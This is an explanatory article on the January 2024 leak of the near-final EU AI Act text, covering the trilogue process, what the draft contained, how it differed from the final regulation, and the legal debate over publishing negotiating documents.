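# The January 2024 leak of the near-final EU AI Act text

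## How the text was negotiated and published

On 22 January 2024, Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor of the Brussels news outlet Euractiv, put an 892-page negotiating document online. It contained the nearly final wording of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. National governments had received the text the day before and were due to vote on it on 2 February. Laura Caroli, an adviser in the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the law, soon published a 258-page version that contained only the draft agreement.

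The AI Act regulates AI according to how much harm it could do. It bans some uses, puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products.

### Who writes an EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal and sends it to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit. These two co-legislators must both approve an identical text before it becomes law. The EU treaties allow them several rounds of amendment, but in practice they try to agree on everything before the first round of formal votes is over. They negotiate a compromise with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues.

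Each government holds the Council's presidency for six months and negotiates on behalf of the others. Spain held it in the second half of 2023, and Belgium took over on 1 January 2024. Two bodies below the ministers oversee the presidency. The Telecom Working Party, a technical group of national officials, examined the AI Act in detail. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, decides how far the presidency may go in the negotiations and approves the result before ministers adopt it.

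The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish presidency sent to Coreper on 24 November 2023, shows how the presidency got its negotiating instructions. The presidency had spent two weeks consulting the Telecom Working Party in meetings and through questionnaires. It then put six questions to Coreper's ambassadors. One was whether they could accept a "light version" of an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which Parliament wanted and the Council's position did not include. The ambassadors' answers became the presidency's new instructions.

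Part of the four-column document, the working table of the trilogue, was attached to that note. Each numbered row holds one small piece of the law. The first column gives the Commission's proposal, the second Parliament's position, the third the Council's, and the fourth the draft agreement, which the negotiators fill in during the talks. Bold italics mark words added to the Commission's proposal, and strikethrough marks deletions. Green rows are ready for the politicians to confirm, red rows still need their decision, and yellow rows need final checks. Row 105, the statement that the law contains prohibitions, has the same words in all four columns and is green. Row 102a, where Parliament wanted a new opening paragraph on the purpose of the law, was still red in November.

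A table like this is useful for seeing which institution got its way on a given line, but it is very hard to read as a law. For that, a reader needs the consolidated text, which sets out the draft agreement continuously, without the three earlier positions.

Neither document was meant to be public. The Council marked the November note LIMITE, which restricts a document's distribution but is not a security classification.

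### From proposal to political agreement

The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The Council unanimously agreed its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. The first trilogue began immediately after Parliament's vote. There, the institutions set out their priorities and told their staff to start work on the whole text.

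The negotiators settled the easier parts first, agreeing on most of the chapter on support for innovation at the second trilogue, on 18 July. They were meant to settle how the law would classify systems as high-risk at the third, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October, but did not do so until the fourth, in Brussels on 24 October. The hardest subjects were still open: the large models behind products like ChatGPT, the bodies that would enforce the law, and the use of AI by the police. By late November, the list for the fifth trilogue had twelve topics.

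That meeting ran from 6 to 8 December 2023 and ended in a political agreement. Bertuzzi, who covered it, counted 36 hours of negotiation. He told Hendrix (2023) in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, a Tech Policy Press interview, that some of his sources were too exhausted to remember details they had discussed twelve hours earlier.

At that point the negotiators had a set of political decisions but only some of the wording. Bertuzzi had seen a couple of working texts, but he told Hendrix that for some articles "there isn't even an agreed text yet". He expected at least four more weeks of technical work and a consolidated version in January. He reported that the maximum fine for using a banned system was 6.5% of a company's global turnover, but warned that the figures might change. In the January text, the maximum was 7%.

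In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note to ambassadors dated 26 January, the Belgian presidency described the January drafting as bringing the recitals into line with the articles. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain its purpose and help courts interpret it. The presidency's description is hard to reconcile with articles that had no agreed wording, though the drafters may have settled it before the new year. Bertuzzi (2024), writing for Euractiv on the day of the ambassadors' vote, reported that the operative parts of the law had been locked while the technical work continued, and that governments seeking changes had therefore tried to influence the preamble.

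For six weeks there was a deal but no public text of it. The delay had ordinary causes. Belgium took over the file on 1 January and, according to *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line* by Cunningham, who advises companies on EU rules at the law firm Bird & Bird, organised a series of technical meetings to produce a consolidated text by the end of the month. Cunningham linked this schedule to the European elections in June, because lawyer-linguists needed some weeks with the text and both co-legislators had to adopt the law before then.

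Governments also lacked a final text, and some objected. At a Coreper meeting on Friday 15 December, Germany, France, Italy and Poland insisted that they would not sign off on the deal until a final text was ready, according to Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023). Cunningham names only the first three. She reports that they declined to endorse the agreement because they had not seen the final text, and that they also had reservations about its substance.

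The official minutes, published as the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2024), show no vote on the AI Act by the three largest member states or any others. The entry for the Act is one sentence recording that the presidency debriefed the committee on the trilogue. At the same meeting, the ambassadors approved a regulation on methane emissions, for which they had a final compromise text. They had no such text for the AI Act, so they could not formally have approved or rejected it.

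Asking to see a law before endorsing it is reasonable, but it was also convenient. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, was already calling the December deal a mere "step" and, Axios reported, warning that France would keep negotiating the details. Bertuzzi was similarly skeptical of the calls from Paris and Berlin, just before the deal, not to rush. He told Hendrix that such messages usually come from people who want to derail a law.

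### 21 and 22 January 2024

In mid-January Bertuzzi reported that the drafters had a hard deadline of Monday 22 January, because the Telecom Working Party was to discuss the text that Wednesday. They finished a day early. The Austrian law firm Schönherr later issued a copy of the draft-agreement column, with its row numbers still in place, as *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024). The title page is marked "Final draft as updated on 21/01" and gives the time as 17h11 on Sunday 21 January.

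The Belgian presidency sent the full table to governments that same Sunday. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that runs its own news service, gave the time as Sunday afternoon, relying on Bertuzzi's reporting. If the file sent was the one stamped 17h11, it must have been late in the afternoon. *AI Act* (2024), a 23 January item from the German news service Table.Media, includes associations and non-governmental organisations alongside the German government among those who had had the document to read "since the weekend". Taken literally, this would mean that copies had left government hands before anything appeared online. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from the opening line of a short news item and other reports of the circulation mention only governments.

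On Monday, Bertuzzi published the full 892-page, four-column document on LinkedIn, with the changes marked in the fourth column. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported that this was almost a day after governments had received the text. According to IAPP, he called publication a "rather unprecedented decision" in the post and cited the public attention to the law. He had followed the law since the Commission proposed it in 2021, and the Canadian podcast Law Bytes introduced him as a journalist whom many regarded as the leading source of information on the negotiations.

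Caroli's version, the consolidated text, came shortly afterwards. Irish Legal News' *Text of EU's historic AI Act leaked* called it "a cleaner version". It ran to 258 pages. According to *Updated draft of the EU AI Act leaked* (2024), a client note from the law firm Lewis Silkin, the first 82 pages were recitals, which come before the first article.

Unlike Bertuzzi, who was a reporter, Caroli worked inside one of the institutions that had written the AI Act. She was on the staff of Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament and one of the two rapporteurs who steered the Act through it, along with the Romanian Dragoş Tudorache. She worked for Benifei for ten years in all and, according to her Tech Policy Press biography, *Laura Caroli*, co-led the negotiations on the law at technical level. IAPP, in its introduction to a later interview with her, called her the lead technical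 negotiator. The wording was already public when she shared her document, the second of the two.

None of these accounts identifies the person who gave Bertuzzi the file, and in his own report of 2 February he mentions the leak only as a Euractiv exclusive. Caroli's reason for sharing the text is also unknown. IAPP and Irish Legal News both reported that she had shared it, but neither quoted her or explained why.

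The draft is dated 21 January, the day governments received it, and that date is sometimes mistakenly given for the leak. Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024), another law firm's note, reports that governments had the document on the 21st and the public on the 22nd.

### From draft to law

On Wednesday 24 January the Belgian presidency presented the text to the Telecom Working Party. Bertuzzi reported that most governments kept their reservations because they had not had time to analyse the text fully. In *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*, a report for the news agency Agence Europe, Mangin wrote that several delegations wanted clarification on open-source software, exemptions and the date of entry into force, and that some complained that inconsistent definitions could create legal uncertainty.

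Two days later the presidency sent the ambassadors the compromise text and formally asked them to endorse it. It also asked for permission to promise Parliament that the Council would accept the law if Parliament adopted it in exactly that form, apart from corrections by the lawyer-linguists. The ambassadors could only accept or reject the text. All 27 accepted it on 2 February, although the outcome was uncertain until the very end (Kroet, 2024, *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act*, Euronews).

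Parliament voted on 13 March 2024, about a month earlier than provisionally scheduled. Little was left to decide by then. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an information note of 18 March on the result, records that the whole negotiated law came before the chamber as a single compromise amendment, number 808, and that nobody tabled another. Members passed it by 523 votes to 46, according to MIAI AI-Regulation Chair's *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*.

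Ministers in the Council of the EU unanimously approved the AI Act on 21 May 2024. (Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the correct date but names the wrong institution. The European Council is a separate body, the summit of national leaders.) The presidents of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU signed the Act on 13 June 2024.

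## What the leaked documents showed

Three of the four columns in Bertuzzi's document, the institutions' earlier positions, were already public. Only the fourth, the draft agreement, was new.

Many rows in Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), the law firm's copy of the fourth column, end with a "Text Origin" label, such as "Commission Proposal", "EP Mandate" (Parliament's position) or "Council Mandate". These labels are unreliable. Row 774, which delays some high-risk rules until 36 months after the law enters into force, is labelled "Commission Proposal", but the Commission had proposed no such delay, and the same point of the article in its proposal was about penalties. The label seems to record where a row started, not who wrote its current wording, which a reader can find only by comparing the columns.

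### One row in four columns

Row 128 defines an AI system. It matters more than most rows because software outside the definition is exempt from nearly all of the law. In Schönherr's copy, the row has no "Text Origin" label.

| Element | Commission (2021) | Parliament (2023) | Council (2022) | Draft agreement (January 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "software" | "machine-based system" | "system" | "machine-based system" |
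| Autonomy | not mentioned | "varying levels" | "elements of autonomy" | "varying levels" |
| Techniques | a list in Annex I | none | machine learning, or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | none |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "a given set" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Must the system infer? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Is content an output? | yes | not mentioned | yes | yes |
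| Adaptiveness | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | the system "may exhibit" it |

The Commission's definition of an AI system depended on a list of techniques so broad that it included ordinary statistical methods. Parliament dropped the list. The Council cut it to two families of techniques and added a requirement that the system infer how to reach its objectives. The draft agreement keeps the structure of Parliament's definition and adds the Council's requirement. The Council's two families appear only in recital 6, as examples.

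Adaptiveness, the ability of a system to change while in use, is in none of the three earlier columns. It came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which had revised its own definition of an AI system in November 2023. The Council of the European Union's note of 26 January confirms that the negotiators changed the definition to bring it closer to the OECD's. Both co-legislators had therefore moved to wording that a third party wrote, although row 128 of the table can look like a win for Parliament.

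The consolidated text has only the last column, so it does not show that the Council had insisted on the word "infers" or that neither of the other institutions had used it. A lawyer arguing over what the word excludes would want to know this, but a company that only wants to know whether its software counts as AI would not need it.

### What December had left open

The institutions had announced the deal on 9 December 2023 in press releases that outlined the bans and gave the highest fine as EUR 35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The leaked draft confirmed both. (The 6.5% that Bertuzzi had reported in December was the limit in the Council's negotiating mandate.) The maximum fine for giving the authorities false information was 1% of turnover in the draft, down from 1.5% in the press releases.

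Much of the new material was in the exceptions to the bans. The draft bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, but allows it for medical or safety reasons. It bans AI predictions that a person will commit a crime, but only if they are based "solely" on profiling or on personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban on sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation does not cover labelling lawfully acquired image collections.

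Live facial recognition by police in public places has the longest set of conditions. The draft permits it for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must also pass its own law before its police may use the technology. None of this contradicts the December announcements, but they did not show how much discretion the police would have.

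### Exemptions from high-risk status

Under Article 6 of the draft, a system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex II. Those laws cover products such as machinery, toys and lifts. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

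Article 6(2a) then lets some Annex III systems out. The general standard is that the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system meets this standard if it does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
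- prepares for an assessment that falls under Annex III

Under one overriding rule, a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk. An exemption could therefore cover a tool that finds duplicate job applications but not one that scores the applicants.

The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request, but nobody has to approve the decision in advance. How strict the exemption is therefore depends on later enforcement. The draft gives the Commission 18 months to publish guidelines with examples of systems that qualify and systems that don't, and lets it change the four conditions.

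### General-purpose AI models

Articles 52a to 52e set the rules for general-purpose AI models. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

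A model falls into that category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is difficult to measure, the draft presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The threshold refers to the total number of steps in training, not the speed of the machines.

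A common rule of thumb, which is not in the draft, estimates the total as

FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is under the threshold. Twice as much text would take it to 1.2 × 10^25, which is over.

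The threshold of 10^25 was a compromise. According to the Council of the European Union's note, the Council had wanted 10^26, and Parliament had at first wanted a figure below 10^25. A model that meets the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and must adjust the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary.

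Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. They can show compliance by following a code of practice. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission cannot impose any in the first year the rules apply.

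These articles were visibly unfinished. They refer to an "Article A", an "Article C" and an "Annex YY", none of which exists under that name.

### The recitals

The recitals look unfinished too, with numbers such as 80z+2, but they contain limits that the articles do not. Article 3's definition of an AI system has no exception for conventional software, but recital 6 excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". Recital 6 is labelled "GSC", presumably for the General Secretariat of the Council, the Council's civil service. Recital 8a excludes pain and fatigue from the emotions that the law covers, so a system that detects when a pilot is tired is not an emotion recognition system.

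Article 52c requires the summary of training content to be "sufficiently detailed", which leaves wide room for interpretation. According to the Council of the European Union's note, recital 60k calls for a summary that is comprehensive in general terms but not technically detailed, and that takes account of trade secrets. Copyright holders would have had to read the recital as well as the article to learn that the summary need not list every work in a training set.

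Recitals cannot override the articles, and the two do not always match. Article 3 includes "psychological" features among those a biometric identification system can recognise, but recital 7a lists only physical, physiological and behavioural ones. The mismatch remains in the final law.

### Facial recognition on recorded footage

The sharpest dispute over the text was about police use of facial recognition on stored video, which the draft calls "post-remote" biometric identification. Some German parliamentarians said late drafting had opened a loophole for this practice.

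Parliament had originally wanted to ban the practice unless a judge had authorised it beforehand and it was necessary to investigate a specific serious crime. In its press release of 9 December, Parliament still described searches for people convicted or suspected of "a serious crime".

In the leaked draft, Article 29(6a) covers searches for a person convicted or suspected of "a criminal offence", with no requirement that it be serious. The police must request authorisation before they use the system or within 48 hours. The deciding authority can be a court or an administrative body whose decision is binding and subject to court review. If the authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They may not run untargeted searches of footage with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal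 effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

The text also exempts the police from needing authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts" linked to the offence. This exception seems to cover an obvious use of the technology, identifying an unknown face in security camera footage.

The parliamentarians had a point, because the draft's safeguards are weaker than the December description. But the safeguards are real, so "loophole" overstates the problem. It is harder to show that late drafting weakened them. The negotiators may have already agreed on the weaker terms in December, and Parliament may have described them generously. Without a public text from December, outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

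### The 36-month mistake

Article 85 staggers the start of the law. The bans apply 6 months after the law enters into force, and the rules on general-purpose AI models, supervisory bodies and most penalties apply after 12 months. The law as a whole applies after 24 months, except that under row 774, "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations" apply after 36 months.

The duties for high-risk AI systems start after 36 months only under Article 6(1), which covers the products in Annex II. The systems in Annex III come under Article 6(2), which has no special date, so the general 24 months applies to them. The Council of the European Union's note also gives 36 months for "high-risk AI systems covered by Annex II" and 24 for most of the law. Some early coverage reported that the duties for high-risk systems would start after 36 months, an easy mistake because Article 6 is titled "Classification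 rules for high-risk AI systems".

The mistake would have led an employer with recruitment software or a bank with a credit-scoring system to plan for an extra year that it did not have. The leaked draft was correct on this point, but readers had to follow the reference back to Article 6 to understand it.

Under Article 83 of the leaked text, most high-risk systems on the market before the 24-month date had to comply only if their design later changed significantly. The text also gave providers of general-purpose AI models already on the market two more years to comply than providers of new ones.

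The AI omnibus, a law proposed in November 2025 and approved in 2026, has since moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

### The leaked, official and final texts

The table compares the main provisions in the leaked draft, the official version that ambassadors received, and the final law, Regulation 2024/1689, which lawyer-linguists had revised and renumbered.

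| Provision | Leaked draft, 21 January | Council version, 26 January | Regulation 2024/1689 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Article 3(1) | Article 3(1), same content | Article 3(1), same content |
| Exemptions from high-risk status | Article 6(2a), four conditions | Article 6(2a), same conditions | Article 6(3), same conditions |
| Recorded footage | Article 29(6a), authorisation before use or within 48 hours | Article 29(6a), same rule | Article 26(10), same rule |
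| Fundamental rights assessment | Article 29a, citing Annex III, points 5(b) and (d) | Article 29a, citing points 5(b) and (ca) | Article 27, citing points 5(b) and (c) |
| General-purpose AI models | Articles 52a–52e, threshold of 10^25 FLOPs | Articles 52a–52e, same threshold | Articles 51–56, same threshold |
| Highest fine | Article 71(3), EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover | Article 71, same amounts | Article 99(3), same amounts |
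| Start dates | Article 85, after 6, 12, 24 and 36 months | Article 85, same periods | Article 113, 2 February 2025 and 2 August 2025, 2026 and 2027 |

Only one change to these provisions between 21 and 26 January could affect anyone's duties. It concerns the fundamental rights assessment, the "light version" from the November note, which public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems must carry out before they start using a system. The two versions cite different points of Annex III for the private users. The Council of the European Union's note describes these users as banks and insurers, which suggests that the drafters were correcting a wrong reference, not changing the policy. Elsewhere they filled in blanks, such as replacing "Annex YY" with "Annex IXc".

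The lawyer-linguists' changes were mostly stylistic. In the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the text of 14 May that the two institutions later signed, recital 6 became recital 12. The January text described an AI system's capacity to infer as going "beyond" basic data processing, which the May text changed to "transcends".

A change to the article on fines after the leak may raise the maximum fine for some companies. The leaked draft applies the percentage limit to an offender that is "a company", while the final law applies it to one that is "an undertaking", which in EU competition law can mean a whole corporate group. If courts read the word the same way here, the 7% limit would be based on the turnover of the whole group, not just that of the subsidiary that broke the rules.

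## The case for publishing and the case for waiting

When Bertuzzi published the table, the institutions had finished negotiating, but neither the governments nor Parliament had voted. Publication could therefore inform the votes without disrupting the trilogues. But the ambassadors were to vote on the text within two weeks, so the public might have lost little by waiting.

### For publishing

Bertuzzi's stated reason, the "massive public attention" to the law, is weak on its own, because people can want to read a document without having any claim to it. He also reported that day, in an article IAPP summarised, that national delegates would not have time to analyse the entire text and would have to concentrate on the key articles. That is a better reason to publish, because other readers may find what the officials miss. The draft contained mistakes that an outside lawyer could have caught,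 such as the apparently wrong cross-reference in the article on fundamental rights assessments.

Kirsten Rulf, who had negotiated the AI Act for the German Chancellery before joining Boston Consulting Group, told Tech Monitor that the schedule was "incredibly tight". She thought it was especially hard for countries like Germany, where several ministries have to agree on a position because each minister runs a department independently (the *Ressortprinzip*). Table.Media reported on 23 January that the German government had no common view of the text. Publication let these ministries discuss the wording openly with outside experts, though it gave them no extra time.

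Companies were also waiting for the text. KI Bundesverband (2024), the German AI industry association, welcomed its publication after what it described as weeks of uncertainty about the December deal, and wrote that it brought urgently needed clarity. This argument is weaker than it looks because even the earliest rules were more than six months away, so most companies could have waited until February.

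A better reason for publishing the text was that the votes on it had not yet taken place. People who read it could still ask a government or a member of Parliament to reject it.

Some outsiders can also usually follow negotiations that are closed to the public. Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, has repeatedly sued the institutions over access to documents. In 2023 he asked whether the best way to protect a decision was to hide negotiations "to which only the lobbies have access" or to let everyone follow them, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council must grant access on request to documents*. If he is right about the lobbies, secrecy mostly disadvantages people who cannot afford a lobbyist.

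### For waiting

A Council official told Tech Monitor that the leaked document was an unofficial version that experts from the Council and Parliament had compiled in technical discussions. The official added that two weeks was an "exceptionally long" time for governments to study a text before a Coreper vote, and that all parties had agreed to this plan in December.

The period was in fact twelve days, and the Telecom Working Party met after only three. Rulf and the official could both be right, since twelve days may be generous by the Council's standards but too short for several German ministries to work through a law of this size. The comparison with earlier laws is a weak defence because it mainly shows how little time governments usually get.

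A more persuasive argument is that the public would not have had to wait long. According to Agence Europe's *Mr De Capitani to bring new case on access to documents*, even Finland's 2019 presidency, which wanted more openness, decided to publish the final result of trilogues only after Coreper had approved it. Under that policy, the AI Act text would have been published on or after 2 February, later than Bertuzzi published it.

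The deal was also still fragile. Bertuzzi himself reported that France was considering whether it could form a blocking minority, a group of governments large enough to stop the law, to win concessions. A public text lets groups that lost arguments in December attack its exact wording, and a reluctant government can cite the resulting controversy.

The institutions had made broader arguments for secrecy in *De Capitani v European Parliament* (2018), an EU General Court case about Europol, the EU's police agency. Parliament argued that publishing a draft compromise would expose its negotiators to pressure from national authorities and interest groups, forcing them to decide too early what to concede, and would make the Council's presidency more wary of sharing information with them. Parliament also relied on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". A provision that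 looks harmless may be one side of a trade, so disclosing it can upset the rest of the deal. Finally, readers might mistake provisional wording for an institution's settled position.

The worry that leaks harden negotiating positions hardly applies to the AI Act, because the negotiators had already agreed their compromises. The worry that readers will take provisional wording as final has some support. Bertuzzi called the document "the final text", and The Next Web's *Leaked EU AI Act is 'a wake-up call for organisations'* (2024) called it the "final version", while Lewis Silkin warned clients that it was "not necessarily final". But this could do little harm, because the main provisions barely changed afterwards. Readers could have made the most serious mistake, about the 36-month start date, with the official text too.

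### How the General Court tested the arguments for secrecy

The Europol case concerned the same kind of document that Bertuzzi published. In April 2015, De Capitani asked Parliament for the multi-column tables of all laws then in trilogues. He relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right of access to the EU institutions' documents. Parliament refused because the request covered too many documents, so he limited it to justice, home affairs and data protection. Parliament then found seven tables and released five in full. It withheld the fourth column of the other two, which both concerned a new law on Europol. One column contained provisional compromise texts, and the other contained the Council presidency's preliminary reactions to Parliament's amendments.

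Parliament relied on an exception in Article 4(3) of the regulation. Under this exception, an institution must refuse access to an internal document on a matter it has not yet decided if disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The courts interpret the exception strictly. The institution must explain how releasing the particular document would cause specific, actual and serious harm, and the risk of that harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not purely hypothetical. It does not have to prove that the harm will happen, but its decision must give tangible reasons for expecting it.

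The Council and the Commission joined the case on Parliament's side and asked the judges for a general presumption that the fourth column stays secret while trilogues continue, which would have let an institution refuse access without examining the particular table. The General Court of the EU rejected the presumption. EU courts had accepted such presumptions only for files in administrative or judicial proceedings, never for lawmaking. Parliament estimated at the hearing that 70 to 80% of EU laws go through trilogues, and the co-legislators mostly adopt the results without substantial changes. The presumption would therefore have hidden the decisive stage of most EU lawmaking.

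Without a presumption, Parliament had to justify its refusal for these two tables, and the judges went through its reasons:

- **Sensitivity.** The subject of police cooperation did not make the documents sensitive. The judges read the two columns and found general rules about the agency, drafting notes and empty cells, with nothing about police operations.
- **Outside pressure.** Public comment on a provisional deal is part of citizens' democratic rights. Pressure can justify secrecy only if the institution shows that it is real and likely to affect the decision substantially, and Parliament had no such evidence.
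- **Provisional wording.** The public is "perfectly capable of understanding" that a draft may change.
- **Trust between institutions.** The treaties already oblige the institutions to cooperate sincerely, and Parliament had no evidence that disclosure would prevent this.
- **Space to think.** Parliament had itself stated in a 2011 resolution that trilogues were not a separate "space to think". Negotiators could also talk freely before entering anything in the fourth column.
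- **Temporary secrecy.** De Capitani put the average length of trilogues at seven to twelve months, and nobody contradicted him. A promise to release the tables afterwards could justify secrecy in every trilogue, which would bring back the rejected presumption.

On 22 March 2018, the Court annulled Parliament's refusal.

The answer on outside pressure demands evidence of what happens when an institution releases its tables, and there will be little if the institution has always kept them secret. The answer on provisional wording makes an assertion about readers that coverage of the AI Act leak only partly supports. Letting negotiators talk before they write anything down also has a drawback, because they have a reason to write less in the table if it becomes public. Still, it seems right that the institutions carried the burden of proof, because they wanted to keep the public from seeing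 laws that would bind it.

The ruling governs access on request and does not require institutions to publish trilogue tables automatically. Access Info (2018), which campaigns for the right to information, welcomed the judgment but acknowledged this limit. The Court also rejected De Capitani's claim that Parliament had no discretion to refuse access, and left institutions free to refuse requests in "duly justified cases". The judgment therefore did not authorise anyone to leak the AI Act or oblige the Council to put the table online.

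### The later De Capitani rulings

The Council tried to exempt its internal papers from this reasoning. In 2020, De Capitani asked for documents on tax transparency for multinational companies that national officials had exchanged in the Council's Company Law working group. The Council released seven and withheld seven. It argued in court that trilogue tables come after the Council has adopted a position, while working-group papers are preparatory exchanges at "technical level".

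The General Court of the EU, in *De Capitani v Council* (2023), ruled on 25 January 2023 that whether a document is "technical" is irrelevant to the exception. The officials in a working group speak for their governments, and their proposed amendments are part of ordinary lawmaking. This weakens the Council official's description of the AI Act table as the product of technical discussions. The description is accurate, but it would not have been a reason to refuse access. (Belgium, whose presidency sent the AI Act table to governments alone, had supported De Capitani in this case.)

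The judges rejected De Capitani's larger argument that the EU treaties no longer allowed institutions to use the decision-making exception for legislative documents at all. They held that there is no unconditional right to see such documents.

They also considered when disclosure comes too late. The Council released the seven papers on 14 June 2021, after it had adopted its position and two weeks after a trilogue deal. De Capitani had wanted to start a public debate before the Council took its position, so for his purpose the release was not "in good time", although the law had not been formally adopted. The AI Act text leaked even longer after its own trilogue deal. The leak could inform the votes, but it was late for anyone who wanted to change the text.

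On 29 October 2025, in *Emilio De Capitani v Council of the European Union*, the EU's General Court annulled the Council's refusal to release two compilations of governments' comments on EU migration laws. The Council's reasons were so general that they could have covered almost any paper on a sensitive law. France, supporting the Council, argued that the compilations showed some governments' "red lines" and where others were flexible, and that hostile actors could exploit this. These reasons were more concrete than those in the earlier cases, but the judges could not consider them because the Council had not given them when it refused access. France's argument remains largely untested. It would also be hard to apply to the AI Act table, which sets out the institutions' positions, not those of individual governments.

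De Capitani also wanted the Council to publish in its public register the documents it had already given him. The judges dismissed that claim as inadmissible because the right of access does not include publication in the register, and the regulation's separate rule on direct access to documents applies only "as far as possible". El Harch's commentary on the case, *Reasserting Transparency Standards in EU Legislative Procedures*, argues that the Council still works with an implicit presumption of confidentiality, and that courts can do little about it because they judge refusals document by document.

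### Different duties for a journalist and for staff

The arguments so far concern what the institutions should disclose. What Bertuzzi and Caroli were allowed to disclose is a separate question, and the answer differs between them.

Bertuzzi owed the institutions no duty of secrecy. When LIMITE documents appeared in the press in 2013, Corsepius (2013), then the Council's secretary-general, complained to the member states in *Disclosure of confidential documents* that such leaks broke the treaties' rules on professional secrecy and damaged "frankness and mutual confidence". He described these rules as obligations of the EU institutions and governments, not of newspapers. If anyone broke a duty in the first AI Act leak, it was whoever gave Bertuzzi the file.

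*Handling of documents internal to the Council* (Council of the EU, 2018) sets out the duties of people who hold a LIMITE document. They should keep it in locked furniture when not using it, and shred or tear it up when they no longer need it. They may share it with officials of national governments, the Council and the Commission. Council officials may also give it to Parliament, on the understanding that Parliament will not publish it without authorisation. Nobody may pass it to the media or the public without permission, and staff of other institutions must consult the Council's General Secretariat before making it public.

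A LIMITE marking is not in itself a reason to refuse an access request, which the Council must still judge under Regulation 1049/2001. According to EUobserver's *EU said to break own laws by keeping documents secret*, a legal report for the Dutch parliament found that marking all internal Council documents LIMITE was "incompatible with European transparency law".

These rules may not have covered what Caroli posted. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), the presidency's note to ambassadors dated 26 January, carries the LIMITE marking, but reports of the leak do not mention whether the earlier documents did. Experts from Parliament had also helped compile the text, so her file may not have been a Council document.

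EU officials have a wider duty of confidentiality under the European Union's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC), laying down the Staff Regulations* (1962). Article 17 prohibits "any unauthorised disclosure of information received in the line of duty", even after an official has left the service. It exempts information that "has already been made public or is accessible to the public".

An official can ask for permission to disclose information. *the OFFICI@L* (2023), the newsletter of the staff union Renouveau & Démocratie, explains that the institution must then weigh the public's interest in the information against the EU's interests. If the institution does not reply within four months, the official still has no permission. By contrast, under Article 17a, an official who wants to publish anything about the EU's work must tell the institution in advance, and may assume it has no objection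 if it does not raise one within 30 working days. Article 17a does not override the duty of confidentiality in Article 17.

The European Union's rules also protect whistleblowers, but only those who report possible illegal activity or serious misconduct to their superiors, the EU's anti-fraud office or certain other authorities. These protections do not cover publishing a draft law.

Whether Article 17 applied to Caroli depends partly on her contract. The Staff Regulations define an official as someone appointed to an established post, while other staff have separate conditions of employment. Reports of the leak call her an adviser but do not specify her type of contract or whether she had permission.

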